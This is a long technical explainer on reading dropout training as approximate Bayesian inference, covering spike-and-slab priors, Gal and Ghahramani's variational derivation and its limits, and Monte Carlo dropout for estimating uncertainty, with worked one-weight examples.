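# Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference: the variational reading, spike-and-slab priors, and what they leave unexplained

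## Before 2015: dropout, Bayesian inference and spike-and-slab priors

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that switches units off at random. A neural network is a stack of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions fit the training examples. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, which happens when a large network fits chance patterns in its training data and then predicts badly on new data.

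An ordinary neural network makes predictions without reliably indicating how uncertain they are. The standard Bayesian remedy is to work out how probable each setting of the weights is given the data, then average the predictions of all the settings, weighted by those probabilities. This takes a great deal of computation for neural networks. In 2015 and 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued that training with dropout, which randomly switches off units, already approximates this calculation. On their account, a user can estimate the network's uncertainty by leaving dropout on at prediction time and measuring how much the predictions vary between runs. Other researchers have instead treated the random switching as part of the model's prior. This section explains how dropout works, the Bayesian terms needed to follow the dispute, and the spike-and-slab prior, an older statistical device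 that also turns weights on and off.

### The dropout algorithm

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) attributes overfitting to units that are useful only in combination with a few particular other units. These combinations fit the training set but fail on other data. Dropout breaks them up by omitting each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) with probability 0.5 each time the network processes a training example.

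*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gave the general form of the method, in which each unit has a keep probability p and a drop rate of 1 − p. (Some papers use p for the drop rate.) For each training example, the algorithm draws a new mask, a vector with one entry per unit, where each entry is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each unit's output by its entry, computes the prediction and error with the thinned network that remains, and backpropagates the error through that same network to find how each weight should change. Weights that the thinned network does not use get no change from that example. Multiplying a unit's output by zero has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so a mask on the units is also a pattern of zeros in the weights.

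A network with n units has 2ⁿ thinned networks, which all share one set of weights. One network that Hinton and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 800 units, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹ masks on the hidden units alone. Training went through the images 3,000 times and so drew at most 180 million of these masks. Almost every thinned network therefore gets its weights entirely from the training of others.

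At test time the original recipe has no randomness. Every unit is on, and the user multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by p, so that the input to the next layer equals its average over the masks. For example, if p = 0.5, a unit with output 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.8 contributes 2.4 half the time during training and 0 otherwise, which averages 1.2. At test time the halved weight gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on every pass. The match holds only up to the next nonlinear function. If the next unit subtracts 1.8 from its input and returns zero for anything negative, its average output over the masks is 0.3 (0.6 half the time), but its output in the scaled network is zero because 1.2 − 1.8 is negative. Hinton and colleagues proved that with a single hidden layer and a softmax output, which turns scores into class probabilities, the scaled network gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions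 of all the thinned networks. For deeper networks they relied on the observation that the scaled pass performed about as well as an average over many random ones.

Dropout gave large gains in accuracy. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropping half the hidden units and limiting the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. On a thousand-class version of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, dropout in one layer cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

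Both papers already compared dropout with Bayesian averaging and presented it as a faster substitute. Srivastava and colleagues called the average over all parameter settings, each weighted by its probability given the data, the "Bayesian gold standard", and aimed to approximate it with far less computation. Hinton and colleagues noted that Bayesian averaging gives more weight to the models that the data support, whereas dropout with probability 0.5 gives all the thinned networks equal importance and relies on the shared weights to adapt. Neither paper used the masks to measure uncertainty.

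### Bayesian inference with a single weight

A model with one weight and one observation is enough to introduce the Bayesian terms:

y = w + ε, with ε ~ N(0, 1).

Here w is the unknown weight, ε is random noise, and N(m, v) stands for the normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and variance v. The *prior* is what the analyst assumes about w before seeing any data; let it be N(0, 1). The *likelihood*, p(y | w), is the probability density of the data for a given w. (With brackets, p denotes a density; alone it is dropout's keep probability.) Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product:

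p(w | y) = p(y | w) p(w) / p(y).

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the distribution of the weight given the data. If y = 2, the posterior is N(1, 1/2). Its mean is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the observed 2, and its variance is half that of the prior. The divisor p(y), called the evidence, is the density of the observation averaged over the prior, about 0.104 here.

The *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori) is the most probable setting of the weights under the posterior, here w = 1. Ordinary network training is usually a search for such a point. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights, called weight decay.

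A MAP estimate leaves out the spread of the posterior, which the *predictive distribution* includes. To predict a new observation, one averages p(y | w) over the posterior, which gives N(1, 1.5). The noise ε contributes 1 to the variance, and no amount of data will reduce this *aleatoric* uncertainty. The remaining 0.5 is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing w. After n observations it is 1/(n + 1), so 99 observations would reduce it to 0.01. A prediction from the MAP estimate alone would have a variance of 1 however little data there was. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, uses the plainer names data uncertainty and model uncertainty. The notes give the example of a model trained on a sine curve only between −π and π. Outside that interval its predictions are wrong, and its estimated uncertainty rises.

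Gaussian processes give such answers exactly for whole functions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A covariance function, or kernel, sets the covariance between the values at any two inputs. Suppose the function has prior variance 1 everywhere, and we observe y = 2 at one input, with noise of variance 1. At another input whose value has correlation ρ with the first, the posterior mean is ρ and the posterior variance is 1 − ρ²/2. Close to the observation, ρ is near 1 and the variance is near 0.5, as for the single weight. Far away, ρ falls to 0 and the variance returns to its prior value of 1. The time needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of observations, which makes it too slow for large data sets. In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a network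 with one hidden layer and independent random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer grows wider, which is why Gaussian processes appear in arguments about neural networks.

### Variational inference and MCMC

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over a network's weights as prior times likelihood, up to a normalizing constant. That constant is the evidence p(y), an integral over all the weights, which is intractable when there are many of them. Two families of methods avoid computing the integral, and they differ in what the user has to do.

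*Variational inference* turns the problem into optimisation. The user picks a family of simple distributions q over the weights, for instance all independent Gaussians, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between q and another distribution r:

KL(q ‖ r) = E_q[log q(w) − log r(w)],

where E_q stands for the average over draws from q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q gives positive probability to a set of values to which r gives none. The divergence from q to the posterior looks impossible to compute, since the posterior is the unknown. An identity solves this:

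log p(y) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior), where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(y | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) contains only the likelihood, the prior and q, all of which the user knows. The log evidence on the left-hand side does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers q's divergence from the posterior by the same amount.

In the one-weight example, the log evidence is log 0.104, or −2.27. If q starts as the prior, N(0, 1), the expected log likelihood is −3.42 and the divergence from the prior is 0. The ELBO is therefore −3.42, and the remaining 1.15 is the divergence of q from the posterior. Changing q to N(1, 1/2) raises the ELBO to −2.27 and closes the gap, because the posterior in this model is Gaussian. When the posterior has a shape outside the chosen family, a gap remains even at the best q, however long the optimisation runs. The choice of q is separate from the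 model of how the data arose, so two people can agree on the prior and the likelihood and still get different answers by picking different families for q.

*MCMC* (Markov chain Monte Carlo) draws a sequence of weight settings, each depending on the one before, whose distribution converges to the posterior. In the simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, a random step from the current w proposes a new value, and the algorithm computes a score, prior times likelihood, for both. If the new value has a higher score, the chain moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the current one, and stays put if it doesn't move. This ratio equals the ratio of the posterior densities, because the evidence cancels. In the example, the score at w = 1 is 2.7 times the score at w = 0, so the chain always accepts a proposed move from 0 to 1 and accepts the reverse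 move 37% of the time. Another version, Gibbs sampling, updates one unknown at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the current values of all the others.

An MCMC user supplies only a prior and a likelihood, with no q to choose, and the error shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. But it is hard to know how many steps are enough, and each step of the standard algorithms goes through the whole data set. Successive samples resemble each other, and a chain can stay in one region for a long time without any sign that it has missed the others. Variational inference is much faster and scales to large networks, but its error depends on q. Hinton and colleagues had MCMC in mind in 2012 when they called dropout considerably simpler than Bayesian averaging.

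### Spike-and-slab priors

Statisticians were switching weights on and off long before dropout, but they did it to select variables. In a regression with many candidate explanatory variables, most may have no effect, and the analyst wants to know which ones do. A spike-and-slab prior therefore assumes that each weight is either zero or drawn from a wide distribution. Ishwaran and Rao (2005), in *Spike and Slab Variable Selection*, trace the term to Mitchell and Beauchamp's 1988 prior, which mixed a point mass at zero (the spike) with a uniform distribution (the slab).

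In a popular 1993 variant, George and McCulloch replaced the point mass with a second normal distribution of very small variance, so that an "off" weight is close to zero but not exactly zero. A 0-or-1 indicator records which distribution a weight came from. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018) explain in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* that a narrow continuous spike makes sampling easier than a point mass does. However, it never shrinks weights all the way to zero, whereas a point mass removes off weights from the model. In both versions the quantity of interest is the posterior inclusion probability, the probability given the data that a weight is on.

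The one-weight model shows how the data change that probability. The model is still y = w + ε with noise of variance 1, and y is still 2, but now half the prior's mass sits on w = 0 exactly and the other half follows N(0, 1). For any number of weights, Malsiner-Walli and Wagner give the rule that the posterior probability of an on/off pattern is proportional to its prior probability times the density of the data under that pattern, averaged over the prior for the weights that are on.

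- If the weight is off, y is pure noise with distribution N(0, 1), and its density at 2 is 0.054.
- If the weight is on, y is the sum of the weight and the noise, with distribution N(0, 2), and its density at 2 is 0.104.

The two patterns each had prior probability 0.50, so the posterior probability that the weight is on is 0.104 / (0.104 + 0.054), or about 0.66. How the probability changes depends on the observation. An observation of 0 would have lowered it to 0.41, and an observation of 4 would have raised it to 0.97.

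The posterior is a mixture that puts probability 0.34 on exactly zero and spreads the other 0.66 over N(1, 1/2). Its mean is 0.66 and its variance is 0.55, of which 0.23 comes from not knowing whether the weight is on and 0.33 from not knowing its size if it is. The MAP estimate does badly here. It is zero, because zero is the only single value with positive probability, although the weight is nonzero with probability 0.66.

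The width of the slab matters too. If N(0, 1) is replaced by a slab with standard deviation 100, the on-probability after the same observation of 2 falls to 0.07, because such a wide slab has very little density near 2. The prior probability of 0.5 is not neutral either. O'Hara and Sillanpää (2009), in *A Review of Bayesian Variable Selection Methods*, point out that it makes all subsets of variables equally probable and therefore favours models that contain about half of them. With 100 independent candidates, it implies a fairly firm belief that between 40 and 60 have an effect.

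With d weights there are 2ᵈ on/off patterns. George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, put the limit for scoring every pattern at about 25 variables, even with priors that make each score quick to compute. Beyond that they turned to MCMC. With an exact spike at zero, a plain Gibbs sampler that updates the weight and its indicator in turn gets stuck once the weight is zero, because a zero weight implies that the indicator is off, and an indicator that is off forces the weight to be zero. One way to avoid this is to average over the weight before drawing the indicator, as in the calculation above. Linear regression with suitable priors has a short formula for this average, but no such formula exists for a neural network.

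### Kuo and Mallick's indicator

Lynn Kuo and Bani Mallick found another way out in a paper of 1998. They wrote the weight as a product,

w = z β, with z either 0 or 1 and β ~ N(0, 1),

and gave the indicator z and the effect β independent priors. The product has exactly the spike-and-slab distribution of the example: zero when z = 0, a standard normal draw when z = 1. But β itself is never zero, so the chain does not get stuck.

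Kuo and Mallick's Gibbs sampler alternates between β and z. As O'Hara and Sillanpää describe it, the sampler draws β from its posterior given the data when z = 1, and from its prior when z = 0, because the data then carry no information about β. Ntzoufras, in *Gibbs Variable Selection Using BUGS*, gives the general formula for updating z, in which the odds that z = 1 equal the likelihood ratio between z = 1 and z = 0 times the ratio of the priors. Kuo and Mallick's priors on β and z are independent, so the prior on β is the same for both values of z and cancels, leaving the likelihood ratio times the prior odds of z.

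In the one-weight example with y = 2 and even prior odds, the odds that z is on, given β, are exp(2β − β²/2). If z is off and the sampler draws β = 1 from the prior, the odds are 4.5 to 1 and z switches on with probability 0.82. If it draws β = −1, z switches on with probability 0.08. The average of the sampled indicators estimates the inclusion probability. Over a long run z is on in about 66% of the steps, which matches the exact answer from before.

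The sampler needs no tuning, but O'Hara and Sillanpää warn that it moves slowly when the prior on β is vague. In the example, the odds favour switching on only if β lies between 0 and 4. Half the draws from N(0, 1) fall in that range, but fewer than 2% do when the standard deviation is 100, so a chain that is off tends to stay off for a long time. This slow movement is separate from the fall in the inclusion probability that the same wide slab causes.

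With several variables the model becomes yᵢ = Σⱼ βⱼ zⱼ xᵢⱼ + εᵢ, where i runs over the observations and j over the variables. Nalisnick, Anandkumar and Smyth (2015), in *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks*, write out this model with a prior probability of 0.5 that each indicator is 1. They remark that it essentially defines dropout for linear regression more than a decade before dropout for neural networks, but add that Kuo and Mallick were interested in the inclusion probabilities, not predictive performance. A dropout mask on the input units does multiply the same terms by zeros and ones. But zⱼ has no subscript i, so each variable has one unknown indicator for the whole data set, and the purpose of the analysis is to infer its value. Dropout draws a new mask for every example, and in the standard algorithm the experimenter fixes the keep probability.

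## 2015 to 2016: dropout training derived as variational inference

Dropout's changing masks are compatible with a fixed unknown like Kuo and Mallick's indicator if the masks are random samples used to estimate an average over the possible values of one unknown setting of the network. Two earlier papers had worked along these lines. *Fast dropout training* (Wang and Manning, 2013) examined the objective that dropout training implicitly optimises, and sped up training by replacing the random masks with a Gaussian approximation. According to *ICML Highlight*, by the Princeton machine-learning group LIPS, one of the paper's results is that training a one-layer network with dropout approximately maximises a lower bound on the evidence of a logistic regression model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

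Maeda (2014), in *A Bayesian encourages dropout*, treated the mask z as the unknown and the weights θ as plain numbers to optimise. For any distribution q(z) over masks, the log evidence is at least

Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, z, θ)] − KL(q(z) ‖ prior on z).

If q equals the prior, the KL term is zero. Increasing the rest of the bound using a random example and a random mask at each step is then exactly the dropout algorithm. But this q ignores the data, and the bound is loose wherever the data favour some masks over others, so Maeda proposed learning the drop rate. In this account, the masks are part of the model and the weights have no uncertainty.

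In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) treated the weights as the unknowns. They claimed that a network of any depth, with any nonlinear function and with dropout before every weight layer, is mathematically equivalent to an approximation to a deep Gaussian process. A deep Gaussian process is a stack of Gaussian processes in which each takes the outputs of the one below as its inputs. The full argument is in the 2015 appendix, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation: Appendix*.

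### From a Gaussian process to a network

A Gaussian process needs a covariance function, and Gal and Ghahramani chose

k(x, x′) = E[h(w·x + b) h(w·x′ + b)].

Here h is the network's nonlinear function, w is a vector of independent random weights, each N(0, 1), and b is a random bias, a constant added to a unit's input. Each pair (w, b) describes one possible hidden unit. Two inputs have high covariance if random units tend to respond strongly to both.

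This average runs over infinitely many possible units, and the first approximation replaces it with an average over K random ones. Suppose there is a single input and no bias, and h is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The exact value of k(1, 1) is then 0.5. An estimate from 100 random units is typically off by about 0.11, and one from 10,000 units by about 0.011.

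The step from there to a network is exact. Once the K units are given, a Gaussian process with the averaged covariance has the same distribution as the function

f(x) = (1/√K) Σₖ vₖ h(wₖ·x + bₖ), with independent vₖ ~ N(0, 1),

because the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) works out to the same average over K units. This function is a neural network with one hidden layer of K units and output weights vₖ. Gal and Ghahramani then stop treating the hidden weights as K given draws and make them unknowns as well, with N(0, 1) as the prior on each. An observation is f(x) plus Gaussian noise of precision τ, where precision means one divided by the variance.

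The result is a Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian prior on its weights. Neal's theorem connects such networks to Gaussian processes only in the limit of infinite width, and Gal and Ghahramani note that a limit argument makes it hard to transfer properties to finite networks. Their network has finite width, so it only approximates the Gaussian process.

More hidden layers require a rougher approximation. If every process in the stack used the covariance above, two Gaussian weight matrices would stand in a row between neighbouring hidden layers: the output weights of the lower process and the random hidden weights of the upper one. A dropout network has a single matrix there, and the product of two Gaussian matrices has a complicated distribution. For the later layers Gal and Ghahramani therefore picked another covariance, in which only the biases are random:

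k₂(u, u′) = (1/K₂) E_b[h(u + b)·h(u′ + b)],

where u and u′ are the K₂ outputs of the process below for two inputs. They estimate this average with a single random draw of the bias vector b. If the biases are independent across units, a wide layer still averages over many of them, but Gal and Ghahramani give no bound on the error.

These two approximations are needed only for the Gaussian process interpretation. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), starts directly from a neural network with Gaussian priors on its weights and reaches the same dropout objective. A workshop paper by Gal and Ghahramani, *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference*, does the same for arbitrary architectures, including convolutional networks, which need not correspond to any Gaussian process. Under the Gaussian process interpretation, choosing a nonlinear function and a weight penalty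 amounts to choosing a covariance function, which is an assumption about which inputs should have similar outputs.

### The approximating distribution

Arrange the weights between two layers as a matrix in which each column holds the outgoing weights of one unit in the lower layer. The prior for a column w is N(0, I/l²), meaning independent weights with variance 1/l². The number l is the prior *length-scale*, which was 1 above. For the same column, Gal and Ghahramani chose the approximating distribution

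q(w) = p N(m, σ²I) + (1 − p) N(0, σ²I).

Training adjusts the vector m, while the user fixes the keep probability p and the very small width σ in advance. A sample from q is w = z m + σε, where z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and ε is standard Gaussian noise.

If σ were zero, the draw would be w = z m, and drawing all the columns would be identical to applying a dropout mask to a network with weights m. But the derivation requires a positive σ to keep the KL divergence finite. Gal and Ghahramani suggest a value around 10⁻³³, the rounding error of quadruple-precision arithmetic, at which a computer effectively treats the added noise as zero.

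The prior in this derivation is Gaussian, so it gives probability zero to a weight of exactly zero. The masks z exist only in the approximating distribution q, and the prior does not depend on p. Although q resembles a spike-and-slab distribution, both of its components are narrow, and it is part of the inference method rather than the model. If the model is held fixed, changing the drop rate changes the approximation to the posterior but not the posterior itself.

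One coin flip applies to a whole column, so the weights leaving a unit switch on and off together. Gal contrasts this with earlier variational work by Alex Graves, which gave every weight its own independent distribution and so lost all correlations between weights. The coin flip also accounts for nearly all the variance in q. For a single weight, the variance is p(1 − p)m² + σ². With p = 0.5 and m = 1, this is about 0.25 even when both Gaussians are so narrow that σ² is negligible. Each bias gets one narrow Gaussian around a learned value, which is effectively a point estimate.

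### One mask per example

Variational inference now maximises the ELBO, which for N independent examples is

Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, W)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

with W standing for all the weights. Nobody can compute the expectations exactly in a deep network, because each one averages over every possible mask. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each with a single random draw from q.

A single draw gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. Each example can have its own independent draw because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. The model still has one unknown W for the whole data set, and the changing masks are only used to estimate an average over it. Sharing one mask across all the examples in a pass would also give an unbiased estimate, though usually a noisier one.

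The earlier one-weight model, y = w + ε with noise variance 1, prior N(0, 1) and an observation of 2, gives an example of the estimate. With p = 0.5 and m = 1, the weight is 1 in half the draws and 0 in the other half. Apart from a constant, the negative log likelihood is half the squared error, which is 0.5 when the weight is 1 and 2 when it is 0. The average is 1.25. No single draw gives this value, but the mean over many training steps approaches it.

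Training also needs the gradient, the direction in which to change m. Because the coin z does not depend on m, the algorithm can hold the mask fixed and backpropagate the error to m, exactly as dropout does. Gal compared this method, the pathwise estimator, with the score-function estimator, which multiplies the function's value by the derivative of the log density. For x + x², with x drawn from a standard normal, the variance of the estimated gradient with respect to the mean was 4 for the pathwise estimator and 17 for the score-function estimator. For the rapidly varying function sin(10x), the variances were 50 and 0.5 respectively. Gal reports that the pathwise estimator does better on most of the functions that arise in variational inference.

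Training on random subsets of the data adds further noise but no bias, provided that the sum over a subset of M of the N examples is multiplied by N/M. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the noisy procedure converges to optima of the exact ELBO, which may be local for a neural network.

### The KL term

The KL divergence from q to the prior is the average of −log prior(w) under q, minus the entropy of q, a measure of its spread. The first term can be computed exactly. For a Gaussian prior, −log prior(w) is l²‖w‖²/2 plus a constant, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Under q, the column is centered at m with probability p and at zero otherwise, so the average of ‖w‖² is p‖m‖² plus a term in σ. The penalty on m therefore has a factor of p.

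The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no closed formula. Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by assuming that the two components barely overlap. The entropy is then the average of the entropies of the two Gaussians plus the entropy of the coin toss, none of which depends on m. This gives

KL(q ‖ prior) ≈ (p l²/2)‖m‖² + constants

for each column. Their proof relies on wide layers: it takes the centres of the components to be random vectors, and random vectors with many entries lie far apart. The m of a trained network is not a random vector, so the assumption does not literally hold. With σ as small as 10⁻³³, however, the components stay apart unless m is zero to within rounding error. Even if they overlap completely, the entropy formula is off by at most the entropy of the coin toss, which never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 per column. As long as σ is positive, this is one of the milder approximations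 in the derivation.

The constants in the KL divergence, the terms that do not depend on m, grow without limit as σ goes to zero. In the one-weight example with p = 0.5, m = 1 and l = 1, they total 1.1 at σ = 0.1, 3.4 at σ = 0.01 and 74.8 at σ = 10⁻³³, while the part that depends on m is 0.25 at every width. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge this and drop the constants, which do not affect the gradient for m. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) later argued in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the singular q leaves the variational objective ill-defined.

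### Weight decay, noise and length-scale

Putting the pieces together for regression and changing the sign, so that the task is to minimise, gives

(τ/2) Σₙ ‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² + (p l²/2)‖M‖² + constants.

Here ŷₙ is the network's output for example n under that example's random mask, and M is the matrix of all the columns m. Each further layer adds its own penalty, and the biases add (l²/2)‖b‖² without the factor p. Dividing by τN gives

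(1/2N) Σₙ ‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² + λ‖M‖², with λ = p l²/(2Nτ).

This is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay λ. The division does not move the minimum, because it only rescales the objective by a positive constant. This requires τ to be fixed; if τ is also learned, the log τ terms grouped with the constants must be kept.

In the one-weight example N, τ and l are all 1, so λ = p/2 = 0.25 when p = 0.5. The average dropout loss is then

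0.5 × (2 − m)²/2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 m²,

which is smallest at m = 1, the same value as the MAP estimate. Without the factor p in the weight decay, λ would be 0.5 and the minimum would be at m = 2/3, because the penalty would act in full while the data pulled on the weight only half the time. The fitted q puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The exact posterior is N(1, 1/2). Dropout training has found the best member of its family here, and that member has half the right mean and half the right variance. Nothing in the derivation limits how far the best q may lie from the posterior.

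The length-scale l expresses a belief about how quickly the function changes. Dividing all the inputs by l has the same effect as dividing the first layer's weights by l, so l is in the same units as the inputs. If the inputs are converted from metres to centimetres, l must be multiplied by 100 to express the same belief. Gal illustrates this with a network whose nonlinearity is a sine. Its input weights are then frequencies, so a short length-scale allows large weights and rapidly oscillating functions, while a long one favours slow variation.

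The formula ties together the noise level, length-scale, number of examples and weight decay, so they cannot all be chosen independently. With 1,000 examples, p = 0.9, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, it gives τ = 4.5, a noise standard deviation of 0.47. If the data set grows to 10,000 examples and λ stays the same, the implied standard deviation rises to 1.5, although the measurements are no noisier. To keep the model fixed as N grows, λ must shrink in proportion to 1/N.

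Practitioners usually choose λ first, by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. They then compute τ = p l²/(2Nλ), whose inverse enters the predictive variance. The length-scale l comes from prior belief or from a search on held-out data. So τ depends on how the network was regularised and need not match the noise in the measurements. Gal also warns that many software packages minimise the mean squared error without the factor of one half, which removes the 2 from the formula.

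For classification, a softmax likelihood replaces the Gaussian one and τ is fixed at 1. The same steps lead to the usual classification loss with λ = p l²/(2N), so the weight decay determines the prior. Training on the 60,000 MNIST images with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.0005 implicitly assumes l² = 120, a prior standard deviation of 0.09 for each weight.

The factor 1/√K in f(x) keeps the function's size stable as the layer's width K grows, but standard networks leave it out. To compensate, the prior variance of the output weights must be 1/K, which makes their weight decay proportional to K. A single λ hides this dependence on width. If the prior variance does not depend on K, wider networks produce larger function values before training. Gal's plots of random functions from such a prior, with l = 1 and ReLU units, show values in the tens for 32 hidden units and in the hundreds for 4,096.

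### Which networks the derivation covers

Gal and Ghahramani wrote that their results apply to any network that uses dropout exactly as practitioners do. But the derivation in their appendix requires dropout before every weight layer, and they concede there that practitioners do not use it that way. The table shows which common practices the derivation accounts for.

| Practice | Relation to the derivation |
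|---|---|
| Masks before every weight layer, including the input | Inside |
| Weight decay proportional to the keep probability | Inside, with the same l in every layer |
| One weight decay for layers with different keep probabilities | Inside, but l then differs between the layers |
| Masks only before the last few layers | Partly outside: the other layers have point estimates |
| Dropout without weight decay | Outside: λ = 0 needs an infinitely wide prior or noise-free data |
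| A hard limit on the size of incoming weights | Outside: a Gaussian prior gives a penalty, not a limit |
| New masks at every step of a recurrent network | Outside: one draw of the weights means one mask per sequence |
| One pass with scaled weights at test time | Outside: it replaces the average over q with a single network |

The derivation does not cover the MNIST networks that Hinton and colleagues trained in 2012, because they limited the size of the incoming weights and predicted with scaled weights. Image networks of the time usually dropped units only in their final layers, because dropout after convolutions had given worse results. In the Bayesian reading, such a network has MAP estimates for the early layers and an approximate posterior for the late ones, so sampling its masks does not capture uncertainty about the early weights.

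Ordinary training with other kinds of noise is also variational inference if the noise meets one requirement, which Gal called the *KL condition*. The noise must define a q for which, under some prior, the KL divergence from q to the prior changes with m at the same rate as Nτ times the weight penalty. Masks on single weights (DropConnect) and Gaussian noise that multiplies the units both meet it. The Gaussian prior satisfies the condition approximately for dropout masks. For multiplicative Gaussian noise, *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), written in parallel with Gal and Ghahramani's work, showed that only a log-uniform prior, uniform on the logarithm of a weight's size, makes the KL term independent of the weights.

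The result is still in use in its original form. *Deep Probabilistic Spatial Modeling for Multivariate Mixed-Type Responses* (2026) uses dropout to fit a deep Gaussian process to geographical data because MCMC would take too much computation, and extends the likelihood to outcomes of several types. *Uncertainty-Aware Neural Multivariate Geostatistics* (2026) rederives the same objective with several masks per example instead of one and a penalty of p/2 times the squared mean weights. Shorter accounts tend to omit the conditions. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) states without conditions that training with dropout and L2 regularisation (weight decay) implicitly optimises the ELBO, which is true for the first three rows of the table.

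### Why dropout regularises

Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout reduces overfitting because it approximately averages over the weights instead of using one setting of them. When p = 1, q shrinks to a single point at m, and the same derivation gives ordinary training with weight decay, which is MAP estimation. The KL term gives a penalty of the same form in both cases, so whatever dropout adds beyond weight decay must come from the expected log likelihood, which averages over the weights.

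For regression, the average squared error over masks splits exactly into two terms:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = (y − E[ŷ])² + Var(ŷ).

In the one-weight example, the average squared error of 2.5 is the sum of 2.25, the squared error of the averaged prediction, and 0.25, the variance of the predictions across masks. The loss therefore rises when the thinned networks disagree, so training favours weights whose predictions do not depend on any one unit. This agrees with Hinton and colleagues' original account of dropout as a way to break up fragile combinations of units.

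For a single linear layer, the variance term is p(1 − p) Σⱼ mⱼ²xⱼ², which penalises squared weights more when the inputs are large. The factor p(1 − p) is greatest at p = 0.5. Work from 2013 had already reached both conclusions without Bayesian inference. Maeda recounts that one group described dropout as weight decay that adapts to the scale of the inputs, and another found that its regularising effect was strongest at a rate of 0.5. The split into error and variance holds for any random prediction, whether or not the noise approximates a posterior.

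The variational reading adds to these accounts by explaining why weight decay goes with dropout. Weight decay penalizes q for moving away from a Gaussian prior, and the formula gives the size of the penalty, including the factor p. The variational reading also covers variants of dropout. Gal and Ghahramani objected that the earlier analyses could not explain why multiplying units by Gaussian noise works about as well as switching them off. In their framework, the Gaussian noise is another choice of q.

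The equal performance of the two kinds of noise can also count against the explanation. Masks give an approximating distribution with two separate peaks per weight, while Gaussian noise gives one with a single peak. If both regularise equally well, good accuracy is weak evidence that either distribution resembles the true posterior. The derivation shows that dropout optimises an approximation to the posterior, which is enough for a user who needs only better predictions, but reading uncertainty from the spread of q requires a close approximation.

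## 2016: reading uncertainty from random masks, and the first tests

If dropout training fits an approximating distribution q to the posterior over the weights, each random mask at prediction time gives a draw from q. The spread of the predictions over many masks then measures the uncertainty about the output under the fitted q. Gal and Ghahramani called this procedure Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. It doesn't change training, so users can apply it to a network already trained with dropout.

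### The procedure

For a new input, the user draws fresh masks for the layers that had dropout in training, runs the network, and repeats this T times to get outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. For a network with one output, the estimates are

mean ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ,

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean².

The last two terms of the variance are the sample variance of the passes, and τ is the noise precision from the derivation. The approximate predictive distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each mask, centred on ŷₜ with variance 1/τ. The formula follows because the variance of a mixture is the average variance of its components plus the variance of their centres. On the variational reading, 1/τ is aleatoric uncertainty and the variance across masks is epistemic.

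Suppose two hidden units contribute 1 and 3 to the output for some input, and dropout removes each with probability 0.5. The four possible masks give outputs of 0, 1, 3 and 4 with equal probability, so the mean is 2 and the variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. A single pass with scaled weights also gives 2, because no nonlinear function follows, but it gives no estimate of the variance. The estimated mean is typically off by about 0.5 with 10 random passes and by about 0.05 with 1,000. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for most of their plots and found that 10 already gave a reasonable estimate. The passes are independent and can run in parallel, but the total computation still grows with the number of passes.

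None of the four masks gives an output of 2. If the noise is small, the predictive distribution has four separate peaks and almost no density at its mean. Gal and Ghahramani expected multiple peaks and wrote that the mean and variance "only give a glimpse" of the distribution.

For classification, the user averages the class probabilities over the passes, with no noise term to add. Uncertainty is measured by the entropy of the average or by the variation ratio, the share of passes whose predicted class differs from the most common one.

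### Where the noise term comes from

The user's settings determine the noise variance, 1/τ, through the formula τ = p l²/(2Nλ). With p = 0.95, a length-scale l of 0.01, N = 500 examples and a weight decay λ of 10⁻⁶, τ is 0.095, so the noise variance is about 10.5 and the standard deviation about 3.2. With this much noise, the two-unit example would have a predictive variance of 13.0, about four fifths of which would come from the settings.

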